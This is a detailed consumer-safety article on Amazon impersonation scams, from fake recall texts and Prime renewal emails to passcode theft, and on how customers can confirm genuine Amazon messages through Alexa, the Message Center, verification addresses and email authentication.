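Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies coerced confessions, told Cowles that people get others to comply through small steps, each taking the victim further from what they know to be true. This suggests that a check helps most at the start. At 12:35 Cowles had to doubt only a stranger's story about some iPads. By mid-afternoon she was afraid of arrest, and learning that Amazon hadn't called might not have reassured her.

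Both women had doubts. Cowles told Sarano she did not believe he was a CIA agent, but Market Realist reports that he sent a picture of a badge and she carried on. Strange said she probably always wondered whether it was real. A clear no from Amazon might have convinced them to hang up. But scammers can prepare for this. Cowles's callers told her that her laptop had been hacked, and a victim who believes that may not trust Alexa's answer either.

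Sometimes a short pause is enough for a customer to spot the scam. The man in the Better Business Bureau report put the customer on hold while he pretended to cancel the iPhone order. The customer searched for the Albany address, found a scam alert and hung up before the man came back.

A customer can also use the Alexa check during a phone call by putting the call on speaker and typing the question into the Amazon app. Typing is better than asking an Echo device because the caller could hear a spoken question. Hanging up first is better still because the caller then can't explain the answer away. Anchorage Daily News' *What everyone can learn from the woman who lost $50,000* (2024) treats fear itself as a reason to call someone else, such as a partner or friend.

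### AARP's advice

Amy Nofziger, who directs AARP's support for fraud victims, told the organisation that people should use the Alexa check alongside what they already know about scammers' tactics. This is sound advice, because a customer who doesn't recognise a common scam may never think to use the check.

Customers can also recognize some scam calls without any check. According to AARP, Amazon says it will never ask customers to pay for something over the phone, buy a gift card for any service or download software to connect with customer service. Customers should hang up on a caller who asks for any of these, even if Alexa has said the call is genuine.

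Nofziger adds that if you have a gut feeling that something is a scam, "it probably is". Not having that feeling does not mean you are safe, because a skilled scammer may arouse no suspicion or may be able to explain it away. Cowles wrote that if it was a scam, she "couldn't see the angle". People in her position would benefit most from the Alexa check but have the least reason to think of it, so it is safer to ask Alexa about every unexpected call that appears to come from Amazon than to wait until one seems suspicious.

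## Fake recall texts and Prime renewal emails

A written scam is easier to check than a phone call because the customer can still see the sender, wording and time. Amazon does not text customers about product recalls, so any recall text that claims to be from Amazon is fake. But Amazon does email customers about Prime, and a fake renewal email can look so much like a real one that a customer's vague question to Alexa could describe either.

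### The recall texts of 2026

In spring 2026, scammers were texting people that an item from a recent Amazon order had failed a quality review. Knutsson went through one of these texts line by line in *Amazon recall text scam comes with red flags*. The message began "Dear Amazon Customer", gave a full order number from February 2026, told the reader to stop using the item and offered a refund through a link. It never named the product, and the link's address was a string of random letters with no connection to Amazon.

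A text that names no product could apply to almost anyone who has shopped on Amazon recently. The order number makes it seem personal, and few people remember their order numbers. Trend Micro's *Scammers are impersonating Amazon with fake product recall texts* described versions in the US, the UK and Australia that promised a full refund without a return, which makes the refund look easy to get.

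The scam dates back to at least August 2025, when 6abc's *FTC issues warning about text message scam on fake recall* (2025) reported a federal warning. According to the FTC, the scammers cited a "routine quality inspection". A year later, Kantra (2026), in *Amazon warns that product recall text message is definitely a scam*, wrote that the texts were spreading again and that police from Arkansas to North Carolina had issued warnings. WCPO (2026) also reported a surge. None of these reports gave a count, so the size of the increase is unknown.

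Most of the links led to a fake Amazon sign-in page. The consumer group Which? examined a British version. Ramsey reported in *New Amazon product recall scam to watch out for* that the site used Amazon's current branding and was a week old, so lists of known scam sites may not yet have included it.

Trend Micro found links that led to an endless survey. Visitors answered ten questions about their shopping habits, saw a thank-you screen and then got ten more, while the site collected their IP addresses and device details. A page can be part of a scam even if it never asks for a password.

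### A rule that needs no search

Amazon's *Scam trends* help page states, "We do not send text messages about recalls." When Amazon recalls a product, it sends the buyer a personalised email, puts a banner at the top of the "Your Orders" page and lists the recall under "Your Recalls and Product Safety Alerts". The email may contain links to Amazon pages, so a link alone does not make a recall email fake. Amazon also sends recall alerts through its app, and these can pop up on a phone much as a text does, so customers should check which app an alert came from before deciding it is a fake text.

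If a customer tells Alexa that they got a text about a recall, Alexa can answer that the message isn't from Amazon without knowing the sender or the time. The answer is the same even if the number is spoofed, and AARP relays a report that some of these texts appear to come from an Amazon number. Amazon has not said whether the assistant applies rules like this one or searches the record every time.

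The rule covers only texts, so a fake recall email would still need a search. The rule also doesn't show whether the customer's product is safe, since a scammer's text could reach someone who happens to own a recalled item. The customer can check the product's status on the recalls page.

Taylor Frost Smith, an Amazon customer, received a text claiming that a product she bought in December had been recalled and that the recall affected only eighteen people. According to Geekspin's *Dangerous new Amazon scam uses fake recall notices to steal your info*, which relays Consumer Reports, she asked Rufus, Alexa for Shopping's predecessor, about the product recall instead of the message. Rufus told her there was no such recall and that the text was probably phishing. This worked because nothing she had bought was under recall. If something had been, the same question could have made the fake text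 look genuine.

### Prime renewal emails

Amazon reported a rise in membership renewal scams in March 2024. Malwarebytes' *Amazon warns 200 million Prime customers* (2025) reported that Amazon was emailing Prime members about them by July 2025. The fake emails say Prime will renew at an unexpected price, and some include personal information scammers obtained elsewhere. Customers trying to avoid the charge are the most likely to press the "cancel subscription" button, which leads to a fake sign-in page. Amazon's Abigail Bishop told AARP that many people don't remember when their annual payment is due, which makes the emails plausible.

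Amazon cannot stop this scam with a rule like the one for recall texts, and customers cannot rely on the obvious clues either. An odd price is a good warning, but Epuran's *Amazon Prime Payment Method Update Email Scam* describes a fake email claiming that a payment of $14.99, the usual monthly price, had failed. The sender's address can mislead too. In June 2026, Knutsson's *Fake Amazon email targets shoppers before Prime Day* showed a fake account warning that appeared to come from account_update@amazon.com.

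The customer's own Amazon account is a more reliable way to check a Prime renewal email. *Amazon Email Scam*, from the Putnam County Sheriff's Office, tells people to open the Amazon app or website and select "Prime" to see their membership status, plan and renewal date. This shows whether a payment is due, although it doesn't show who sent the email.

### A real notice and a copy on the same day

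Suppose Amazon emails a customer at 9:10 a.m. to say her Prime membership will renew next week for $14.99. At 3:40 p.m. a scammer sends her a close copy with a "cancel subscription" button. She opens the second email and asks Alexa, "Did Amazon email me about Prime today?"

The correct answer is yes, because of the morning email, but she would take it to mean that the afternoon email is genuine. This risk is inferred from Amazon's published description of the check. No customer or tester has reported such a failure, and an assistant that followed Amazon's policy of confirming only when "completely certain" would ask her which email she meant. If it did say yes, she could still notice that the time in its reply didn't match the afternoon email.

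| Detail | Real notice | Copy | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Prime renewal | Prime renewal | No |
| Visible sender | An Amazon address | The same address, or one that resembles it | Only if the scammer did not spoof the real address |
| Price | $14.99 | $14.99 or another amount | Only if the scammer changed it |
| Time | 9:10 a.m. | 3:40 p.m. | Yes, unless the assistant allows a very wide margin |
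| Where the button leads | Amazon | The scammer's site | Yes, but few customers could describe it |

The time is the most useful detail she can easily supply. If she asks, "Did Amazon send me an email at 3:40 p.m. today about Prime renewing for $14.99?", her question describes only the fake copy, so Amazon's record should contain no match.

A rough calculation shows how much the time helps. Assume that Amazon emails a member about Prime on two random days in a 30-day month, and that a fake arrives at a random moment. The chance that a real Prime email falls within the period the customer asks about is then:

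- about 42% for "this week", meaning the seven days up to and including the day of the fake
- about 7% for "today"
- about 0.3% for an exact time, if the assistant allows half an hour either side

The true overlap could be higher because scammers time their messages deliberately. Knutsson's fake account warning arrived shortly before Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, when many customers were already expecting emails from the company.

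### What the whole email preserves

A scammer can copy every visible word of a renewal notice, but the copy has to lead the victim somewhere the scammer controls, which in this example is the page behind the button. A customer who describes the email to Alexa will probably leave out that page's address. Forwarding the email to verify@amazon.com gives Amazon better evidence, because the email contains the full address and the headers. Headers are normally hidden lines that record which servers handled the message and whether it passed checks on the sender's domain.

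Ordinary forwarding usually keeps an email's text and links but replaces its original headers, while sending the email as an attachment keeps everything. Ramsey recommends using an attachment to report scams to Amazon. Even as an attachment, the email may not arrive, because mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails that look harmful, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from APWG, an industry association that collects phishing reports.

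An email's headers can show that it came through Amazon's servers and passed the standard domain checks even though it isn't from Amazon. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a criminal who used Amazon's Simple Email Service, which sends bulk email for other organisations, to reach more than 67,000 people in under three hours. The emails passed the checks because the criminal had set them up for the Slovak domain used to send the emails. A record of Amazon's own messages avoids this problem as long as it leaves out what other organisations send through the service.

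### How AI has changed phishing

AI has made fake emails more polished and much cheaper to personalise. The best evidence on whether this makes people click is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment that targeted 7,741 staff at a German university during phishing training. For the personalised emails, the researchers' software searched the web for each person's address, had freely available AI models summarise the results, and used the summary to write the message. This cost about $0.03 per email.

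| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for AI-personalised emails is a share of emails sent, not emails delivered. The paper concludes that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this is probably an overestimate, because the personalised emails went only to staff with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. Among roughly 300 people who had information online but received the generic AI email, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked, depending on how much information there was. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by about half.

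Fake Amazon messages usually go to large numbers of people, so the generic emails are the closer comparison, and the AI-written one did no better than the one written by a person. The two emails also had different subjects, a password reset and a staff survey, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the writing. The researchers had warned staff in advance, which probably lowered the click rates, and arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter.

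*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a much smaller experiment, which divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% for AI with human help. With about 25 people in each group, one person's click changes that group's rate by four percentage points. Microsoft's 2025 security report also gives 54% for automated phishing, but the figure probably comes from the same research, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

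In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on public social media data more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples. Across 35 AI-written emails, suspicion fell as personalisation rose (a correlation of −0.49). The study tested how the emails looked to readers, not whether readers clicked. The findings are still a reason to take seriously Amazon's warning about personal information in fake Prime emails.

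Criminals were already using AI widely to write spam by 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), based on work with university researchers, estimated that in April 2025 AI wrote 51% of the spam the company detected and 14% of the emails that impersonated a colleague or supplier to steal from a business. Both estimates rely on software that recognises AI writing, and they cover only malicious emails that Barracuda caught.

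The evidence on phishing volume is mixed. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first, and one of its members recorded a 40% rise in phishing texts. But Microsoft detected 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter, down from 8.3 billion in the first, after it disrupted a large service that sold phishing tools to criminals. Both trends can be true, since APWG's total covers websites and Microsoft's covers emails. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

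### Why spelling mistakes are a weaker clue

TechRadar's *Amazon warns millions of users about fake membership subscription emails* (2025) still listed typos and poor formatting among the signs of a fake Prime email. By June 2026, CU Anschutz's *AI-Powered Phishing Threats* (2026) was telling staff and students at the University of Colorado's medical campus that bad grammar and spelling were no longer reliable signs. Barracuda's comparison supports the newer advice, since the AI-written emails it analysed were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people.

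Writing errors are still a reason for suspicion, but their absence is much less reassuring than it used to be. As an invented example, suppose half the emails a customer doubts are fake, and 2% of genuine emails contain an error. If 60% of the fakes also contain one, an email without errors has a 29% chance of being fake. If AI reduces the share of fakes with errors to 10%, that chance rises to 48%. This is close to the 50% the customer started with, so clean writing is almost no evidence that the email is genuine. The exact percentages would differ in practice, but the chance rises whenever fewer fakes contain errors.

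Scammers don't need AI to write the afternoon email in the earlier example. Anyone with a Prime membership receives Amazon's real notices and can copy one word for word.

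## Genuine Amazon messages that are unsafe or hard to confirm

A yes from the Alexa check means that Amazon sent the message, but not that customers can safely do what someone is asking of them. The difference matters a great deal when Amazon sends the message but a criminal makes the request. It rarely matters with a fake recall text, where the scammer does both.

### A real passcode and a fake caller

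Thieves exploit this difference to steal one-time passcodes. Which?'s *Beware of Amazon 'one-time passcode' scams* describes a caller who claims to work for Amazon, usually knows the customer's name and reports suspicious activity, such as an order for an iPhone. The caller then says Amazon is sending a passcode. The text is genuine, because the caller has just entered the customer's phone number on Amazon's sign-in page and clicked "forgot password". If the customer reads out the code, the caller can use it to get into the account.

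ConsumerAffairs' *Watch out for this new Amazon imposter scam* describes an automated version of this call to Ryan, a New York reader, whose phone labelled it "potential spam". A recording told him that someone had tried to change his Amazon password and that he could stop the change by entering a six-digit code. Amazon sent him the code at the same moment, with a warning not to share it. Ryan ended the call, but he said the timing made it convincing.

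When the code arrives as the caller predicted, it shows only that someone typed the customer's phone number into a sign-in page. Anyone can do that, so the correct prediction doesn't count in the caller's favour the way it normally would. Ryan also noticed that the request for the code made no sense. The code proves that the person signing in has the customer's phone, and a caller who has just reached the customer on that phone doesn't need that proof.

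Suppose the call begins at 2:15 p.m. and the code arrives at 2:18. If the customer asks Alexa, "Did Amazon just text me a code?", the correct answer is yes, and she may take it as proof that the caller is genuine. If she asks, "Did Amazon call me at 2:15?", Amazon's record should contain no such call. Only the second answer would protect her, so anyone who receives a message from Amazon during a call should ask about the call.

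### Amazon's rule and its safety tips

Customers can also recognise this scam without checking any record, because Amazon doesn't phone people to ask for passcodes. On its help page about sign-in checks, Amazon promises never to contact customers first to ask for a passcode, but says it may ask people who call customer service to verify their identity. The safety tip in its announcement of the Alexa check is broader and rules out any request for a passcode over the phone.

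The broader version is safer because a customer who finds a scammer's number through a web search places the call herself, so the narrower promise might not put her on guard. ConsumerAffairs (2026) says it is normal to request a code and enter it yourself in the app or website you were already using, but you should never give it to another person. Military Consumer likewise says that anyone who asks for your account verification code is a scammer.

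Amazon adds safety tips to every answer but does not promise that they will include a warning against sharing a passcode when a customer asks about one. When the check confirms that a message is from Amazon, the tips it lists are passkeys and two-step verification, which don't address the immediate danger if a thief is on the phone asking for the code. A better answer would be: "Amazon sent this code because someone is trying to get into your account. Do not give it to anyone, even if they say they work for Amazon."

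Even a well-chosen tip may not help much. The text Ryan received already told him not to share the code, so anyone about to read out a code like his has probably ignored, missed or explained away the same warning. A tip from Alexa would have the advantage of coming from outside the call, but Amazon has published nothing on whether customers follow its tips.

Customers sometimes receive an unrequested code without any call. Amazon reasonably warns that someone may have their password, but the method Which? describes requires only a phone number. *Keep an eye out for One Time Passwords you did not request*, by News_Amazon, tells sellers to reset the password immediately and look for other unauthorised changes. Resetting it is worthwhile in case the thief knows it, but that would not stop someone from clicking "forgot password" again, so the customer still has to keep every later code private.

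### What passcode theft costs

The best official figures on account takeovers come from the FBI, though they cover bank, payroll and health savings accounts rather than Amazon accounts. *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. The criminals often broke in by posing as support staff and asking for a passcode.

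These figures cannot be used to estimate losses from Amazon passcodes. They include victims who typed their details into fake websites and victims who gave a code to a caller, and a thief can take far more from a bank account than from a shopping account. The FBI's findings are still relevant to Amazon customers, because criminals who tricked the owner directly nearly always changed the password and locked the owner out.

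WSB-TV, an Atlanta broadcaster, reported on one customer, Marilyn Bowden, who was locked out of her Amazon account. Parcels were piling up on her porch, including a smart watch and an AI translator, all charged to her credit card. Amazon's staff would not discuss the account with her because her name was no longer on it. She had spent three weeks trying to get help.

A customer in Bowden's position could not sign in to use the Alexa check either, though she could still forward a suspicious email to verify@amazon.com. The check is therefore much more useful before a customer shares a code than after.

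### Codes for the delivery driver

Amazon also uses one-time codes for some valuable deliveries, and customers do have to share these with the driver. Amazon emails the code on the day of delivery and shows it under "Your Orders". Amazon Flex's *Making secure deliveries with one-time password updates* (2025) tells UK drivers to ask for the code at the address and never to accept it over the phone or by message. Drivers can have Amazon resend the code up to three times, so a customer may get several genuine messages about one parcel.

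A genuine delivery code can still lead to a loss. Prakash Gurung, a Londoner who had ordered a £479 iPhone, told Lipson in *Scamwatch* that he gave his code to a driver and received a thin package without his name or address. The code marked the phone as delivered. Amazon refunded him after Which? intervened.

Which?'s *Amazon one-time passwords* describes a customer named Jake, who read his code to a driver who then drove off with the parcel. Amazon first refused a refund because he had shared the code in person, and it took him about eight attempts to get his money back. Confirming that the message came from Amazon would not have helped him. Checking the name on the parcel before reading out the code is sensible, but it would not reveal swapped contents.

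### Real alerts that look fake

Customers may ignore some genuine messages because they resemble scams. The alert that led Renee Stevens to discover the $2,000 laptop order told her to change her passwords, and phishing emails often open with the same instruction.

According to KSL, the thief had the laptop shipped to Texas and paid with someone else's card, presumably stolen, so the order would not have appeared on Stevens's card statement. Amazon has advised customers who get a message about a suspicious order to look for unusual activity in their bank account. If Stevens had done only that, she would have found nothing wrong and might have deleted the alert.

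She did not need to know whether the alert was genuine before protecting herself, because she could change her password without using anything in the message:

| Response to the alert | If the alert is real | If the alert is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its link | The customer secures the account | A scammer may get the password |
| Delete it | The thief keeps access | No harm |
| Open Amazon's app and change the password there | The customer secures the account | The customer loses a few minutes |

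The last response works in both cases, so for this kind of alert it is better than waiting for Alexa to answer. The check is more useful when a customer cannot find the requested action in their account, or when the action would be harmful if the message were fake.

Genuine messages can also look odd enough to worry a careful reader. An old report from KREM 2, a broadcaster in Spokane, Washington, describes a customer named Raye who was trying to recover about $1,640 after someone broke into her account. Amazon's emails to her included the line "Jeff Bezos received your email". When the station asked, an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the emails and the phone numbers Raye had been using were genuine. Most customers cannot get a television station to check for them, but the Alexa check could do so if it covers emails from the staff who handle individual complaints.

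### Verification requests sent to sellers

Sellers risk more than shoppers do by ignoring a genuine message, because Amazon can suspend the account their business depends on. Two posts on Amazon's seller forums show that asking Amazon staff does not always establish whether a message is genuine.

In *Account Verification Email*, Seller_NaH6xIZIx4n6z described an email that asked for a video interview to verify the seller's identity. The seller had already done one when opening the account years earlier and could see no new request in the account. Customer support first said Amazon had not sent the email, then said it had and that the email was not a scam. An Amazon forum moderator later confirmed that it was authentic and said the instructions should be under the account's performance notifications.

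The second case looks like the more dangerous error. In *Unusual message received from Amazon*, Seller_NzIMyA1qfFFNh reported an email that asked the seller to verify a phone number and threatened suspension. Two support agents said it was real. The seller had already replied with the last four digits, and the next email's link led to an error page. The sender's address began with "amazon@" instead of ending in Amazon's domain. A moderator then found that support had called the email phishing in a later case, and referred the account for a fuller review. The thread does not establish who sent the email, but phishing is the more likely explanation.

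Two posts are too few to show how often staff make such mistakes, but they do suggest one cause. The second seller also asked the account health team, which said it could not judge the email because another team handled two-step verification. A single record of messages from every Amazon team would help with this. Amazon says the Alexa check draws on messages from its teams around the world, but it describes the feature as a tool for customers and does not mention sellers. If the record omits messages to sellers, Alexa could wrongly reject a genuine verification request, which could cost a seller their income. Sellers should look for the request in their seller account whatever Alexa tells them.

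### Refund notices from the Prime settlement

Some genuine messages about Amazon come from another organisation. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement includes $1.5 billion in refunds to customers. According to AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200*, Amazon says the refund notices come from the settlement administrator, a separate company, and that Amazon customer service cannot answer questions about them.

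The administrator uses the address SubscriptionMembershipSettlement.com, which contains neither "Amazon" nor "refund". Amazon usually advises people to look for "@amazon.com" in the sender's address, and this address would fail that test. In January 2026, the FTC (2026) listed "Is it legit?" among the questions people had about the emails and referred them to the administrator.

If a customer asks Alexa whether Amazon sent one of these notices, the answer "not from Amazon" could be true and still lead her to discard a genuine message. Amazon has not said whether its record includes the administrator's messages. The published description suggests it does not, because the administrator is not one of Amazon's own teams. It would be more useful for Alexa to explain that Amazon did not send the notice but the company handling its refunds may have.

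The right answer about refund emails has also changed over time. Early in 2026, the administrator sent genuine emails with instructions for claiming a refund. Lake explains in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that the claims process closed on 27 July and that a revised court order in September made all remaining payments automatic. A new email asking customers to file a claim is therefore suspicious, even if it matches an earlier genuine one word for word.

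Throwing away a real payment is more costly than ignoring a notice. The FTC says refunds will continue until April 2027 by cheque, PayPal or Venmo, and that each payment expires after 60 days. The first payments were up to $51. Lake reports that customers may later get up to $149 more, but only if they have already accepted a refund and the total accepted by all customers is below a set amount. Someone who dismisses the first payment as a scam could lose both.

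Scammers can exploit the same uncertainty. KSL's *Amazon Prime refunds are coming. Scammers may be, too* advises customers to be suspicious when someone asks them to do something to "release" the money. But the FTC does tell people to accept their payment on time, which they can do by opening PayPal or Venmo themselves instead of following a link. The FTC also says it will never contact anyone about this refund and that nobody from the FTC or Amazon will ask for money to provide it.

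### Marketplace sellers and delivery drivers

Many purchases on Amazon involve an independent seller, and often an outside delivery company too. Both may have good reason to contact the customer:

| Message | Who sends it | What "not from Amazon" could mean | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or reply from a marketplace seller | The seller, through Amazon's messaging service | The message is fake, or the check counts only what Amazon wrote | "Buyer/Seller Messages" in the Message Center |
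| Call or text from a driver delivering for Amazon | The driver, who may work for a partner company | The contact is fake, or the record omits drivers | "Your Orders" |
| Notice from UPS, FedEx or the US Postal Service | The carrier | Only that Amazon did not send it | The carrier named under "Track Package" |

Amazon requires marketplace sellers to contact buyers through its messaging service, which gives them an encrypted address for the buyer. Sellers can write from their seller account or their own email, and the service keeps the correspondence either way. Amazon's *Contact a Third-Party Seller* tells customers where to find these messages in their account. Amazon therefore has the data to confirm that a seller's message passed through its service.

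Answering only "yes" would still be misleading if a seller wrote the message and Amazon just delivered it. A dishonest seller could use Amazon's messaging service to ask for something unsafe, and a customer might take "official Amazon communication" to mean that Amazon endorses the request. The assistant should name the seller instead. If the seller has contacted the customer outside the service, answering "no" would be useful even if the seller is real, because Amazon does not approve of such contact.

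Calls and texts from delivery drivers are harder to classify. Amazon says drivers from its local and regional partners may call or text about a delivery, and the contact will show "Amazon Order Support" or one of two published phone numbers. The shared numbers suggest the calls pass through a central system, which could log them. Amazon has not said whether it logs them or whether the Alexa check searches those logs.

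The published numbers are not proof either, since scammers can spoof them. The driver's request is a better guide. According to Amazon, genuine drivers ask only how to complete the delivery and never request card or other financial information. In July 2024 the company warned of scammers who posed as drivers and urged customers to click a link to complete a delivery. A customer who gets such a text can ignore the link and look up the parcel under "Your Orders".

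## Amazon's other ways to check and report a message

Besides asking Alexa, customers can check a message by looking for it in their Amazon account, emailing it to Amazon or filling in a form. Many genuine messages also come with an app notification or a logo in the inbox, both of which are hard to fake. For a doubtful email, looking in the account is often better than asking Alexa.

### The Message Center

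The Message Center page in a customer's account lists genuine messages from Amazon. According to Knutsson in 2025, customers can open it on the website by going to "Accounts & Lists", then "Your Messages" and "Inbox". In the app, they open the menu, select "Account", scroll down to "Message Center" and tap "Your Messages".

Customers look for the email in the Message Center themselves, so they don't have to describe it to an assistant. This would help the customer in the earlier example who received a real Prime renewal notice and a close copy on the same day, because the Message Center should list only the real one. She would still have to compare the times, since the two emails could have identical wording.

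Amazon's *How to identify fake emails* states that Amazon did not send any email that is missing from the Message Center. People with more than one Amazon account should check the Message Center of the account for the address that received the email.

It is less clear whether the rule extends to texts and calls. Whittaker wrote in October 2026 that the Message Center records these too, but Amazon's own wording varies. Its help page on scam trends mentions only "authentic emails", while its monthly scam alerts say more loosely that "legitimate messages" will appear there. Amazon's *How to identify fake text messages/SMS* and *How to identify fake phone calls* don't mention the Message Center, although a mention would be most useful there if the Message Center listed texts and calls.

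On this evidence, customers should treat the Message Center as a log of emails. Whittaker may still be right, since he was writing about a recent message from Amazon, and the company could have expanded the Message Center without updating its help pages. Amazon evidently has some record of its calls, since KSL reported that Alexa can check them, but customers may not be able to see it. For now, a message's absence from the Message Center is strong evidence of a fake only if the message is an email, not a text or call. Customers can check whether texts appear there by requesting a passcode text from Amazon and looking for it.

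### Emailing Amazon or filling in a form

People who forward a suspicious email to verify@amazon.com get a reply confirming whether it is genuine. By November 2026, Amazon was also telling people without an account to email that address with questions about calls.

Germany has its own address, verify@amazon.de. *Amazon warnt vor Betrug* (Hesse, 2026) reported that it takes forwarded emails and questions about texts and calls. Amazon told German customers that it could identify a genuine message within moments, but did not guarantee a reply time. Someone with a supposed Amazon employee on the phone should therefore hang up instead of waiting for an email.

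Hesse could not find the German address on Amazon's public help pages, and customers were learning about it from an email. Announcing an anti-fraud service by email is awkward because a scammer could send a similar email with a different address. Hesse sensibly advises people to type the address themselves.

Amazon has not explained how it matches an emailed question about a call to the right phone, so it makes sense to include the number that received the call and the date and time.

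The third option is a verification form on Amazon's customer service pages. Amazon says customers enter details of the message and get an instant result, and that the form is available worldwide. It may suit people who don't know what to tell Alexa, because a form can prompt them for the time and sender before it searches. Amazon has not listed the details customers need to enter or said whether they need an account.

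Amazon also has not said whether the form and the email address use the same record as Alexa. Even if they do, forwarding an email could work when describing it to Alexa did not, because Amazon would then have the email itself.

### App notifications

When Amazon texts a customer about account security, a payment or an order, it can also send a notification through its shopping app. Amazon recommends turning these notifications on because they help confirm that a text is real. Spoofing the number on a text doesn't let a scammer send a notification from Amazon's app.

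A missing notification doesn't prove that a text is fake, since the customer may have turned notifications off or the phone may have been offline. When a notification arrives, the customer should check that it is about the same thing as the text. A person waiting for a parcel could get a real delivery notification a few minutes before a fake delivery text. A notification can also arrive with a passcode that a thief requested, so it doesn't mean the code is safe to share.

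Notifications also let customers respond without using a link in a message. Amazon's *About Security Alerts* tells customers who don't recognise some activity to tap the link in the email or text and select "Deny". This advice is risky because a fake alert can contain a similar link. Customers can respond to the app notification instead, and Amazon will help them reset their password immediately.

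The app has also become more useful because Amazon's order emails now contain less information. Claims Journal's *Amazon's New Order Confirmation Emails Seen Boosting Phishing Risk* (2026) described a customer, Dan Landau, who ordered a portable photo printer and received an email about "luggage". Amazon said it had removed product details from the emails to protect customers' privacy and direct them to its app and website.

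Erich Kron, an adviser to the security-training company KnowBe4, told Claims Journal that people who can't tell what they ordered may be more likely to follow a link, including a scammer's. The concern is reasonable, but Abnormal AI, a company that sells protection against phishing, had seen no conclusive data showing a rise in scams since the change.

### The smile logo and email authentication

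Gmail, Yahoo, Apple Mail and some other email services show Amazon's smile logo beside genuine emails from @amazon.com. Before showing it, the email provider has to establish that the message really came from Amazon's domain, which is the part of the address after the @ sign. This is called email authentication, and it works roughly as follows:

1. **The provider checks the server.** Amazon publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email, and the provider checks whether the message came from one of them. This check is called SPF.
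2. **The provider checks the signature.** Amazon's servers add a digital signature to each email, and the provider tests it with a key that Amazon has published. A scammer without Amazon's matching private key can't produce a valid signature. This check is called DKIM.
3. **The provider compares the domains.** At least one of the first two checks must have passed for the domain that the customer sees in the sender's address. Otherwise a scammer could pass both checks with another domain and still display amazon.com. This rule is part of a standard called DMARC.
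4. **The provider deals with failures.** Under DMARC, Amazon also publishes instructions for emails that fail. A company can ask providers to deliver them anyway, send them to spam or reject them.
5. **The provider shows the logo.** If the email passes, a provider that supports a further standard, BIMI, can display the company's logo. BIMI requires the company to have chosen spam or rejection for emails that fail.

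These checks make it hard to forge an @amazon.com address, but they don't stop lookalike domains. A scammer who registers amazon1.com, the domain in AARP's sample question, can publish a server list and a signature key for it. The email then passes the checks because it came from amazon1.com, so the customer still has to notice that this isn't Amazon's domain.

Scammers would find it much harder to get the smile logo to appear beside a lookalike address, because Gmail and Apple Mail require a certificate from an outside company that has checked the sender's right to use the logo. But anyone can paste the logo into the body of an email. When Claims Journal asked about the vaguer order emails, an Amazon spokesperson said the "familiar Amazon smile logo" helps customers identify authentic messages, which is true only of the logo that the email service displays in the inbox.

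Some email services don't support the logo, so an email without it isn't necessarily fake. Emails with forged addresses can still reach people, because a provider may not follow Amazon's instructions. A scammer can also enter a real Amazon address as the sender's name, which many phones show instead of the actual address.

Customers who check a web address themselves should look at how the domain ends. According to Amazon's help page on scam trends, legitimate Amazon websites "contain" Amazon.com. That test is too loose, because amazon.com.example.net also contains it but belongs to whoever controls example.net.

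### Which check suits which message

| Method | Messages covered | Amazon account needed? | What the customer submits | Where it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message Center | Emails, and possibly texts and calls | Yes | Nothing | At least the US and UK |
| verify@amazon.com | Emails, texts and calls | No | The email itself, or details of the text or call | Worldwide |
| Verification form | Types not specified | Not specified | Details of the message | Worldwide |
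| App notifications | Texts about account security, payments and orders | Yes, with notifications turned on | Nothing | At least the US and UK |
| Smile logo | Emails from @amazon.com | No | Nothing | Wherever the email service supports it |

The Alexa check helps most when a customer has a doubtful text but no app notification, because the table has the fewest good options for that case. US customers can also search Scam Tracker, a Better Business Bureau database of suspicious emails, web addresses and phone numbers that people have reported. A match is a useful warning, but a new scam may not have any reports yet.

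Amazon Business' *Spotting Fake Amazon Emails* (2026), a guide for staff at the University at Buffalo, offers the simpler rule that people who didn't place an order have nothing to verify and should just delete the email. This would have been bad advice for Renee Stevens, who had not ordered the $2,000 laptop but needed to act on Amazon's genuine alert. The guide's other suggestion, to check the account's order history, is much safer.

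### Where to report a fake

Alexa told AARP to forward its made-up email to stop-spoofing@amazon.com, but AARP told its readers to use reportascam@amazon.com. In both *Report a scam* and its November 2026 guidance, Amazon gives the second address to people without an account. Customers with an account can use Amazon's online reporting tool.

The first address still appears in the June 2026 guide from Amazon Business and in *Report Suspicious Emails*, a page from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. Amazon has not said that it closed the address, so the assistant's advice was probably outdated rather than useless. For shoppers, reportascam@amazon.com is the better choice because it appears in Amazon's current advice to them. It is worth typing carefully, since a January 2026 copy of the UK version of Amazon's *Report a scam* misprinted it as reportascam@amazon.com.com, which is a different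 domain.

Neither reporting address can replace verify@amazon.com. *How to Identify a Phishing Attempt?*, an Amazon forum post by Sarah_Amzn, told sellers to forward doubtful emails to stop-spoofing@amazon.com. One seller replied that they had often done this with emails that turned out to be genuine. The automatic reply only told them that Amazon's security department would investigate and warned them not to send any information. A seller who followed that warning could have ignored a real request from Amazon.

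### What happens after the answer

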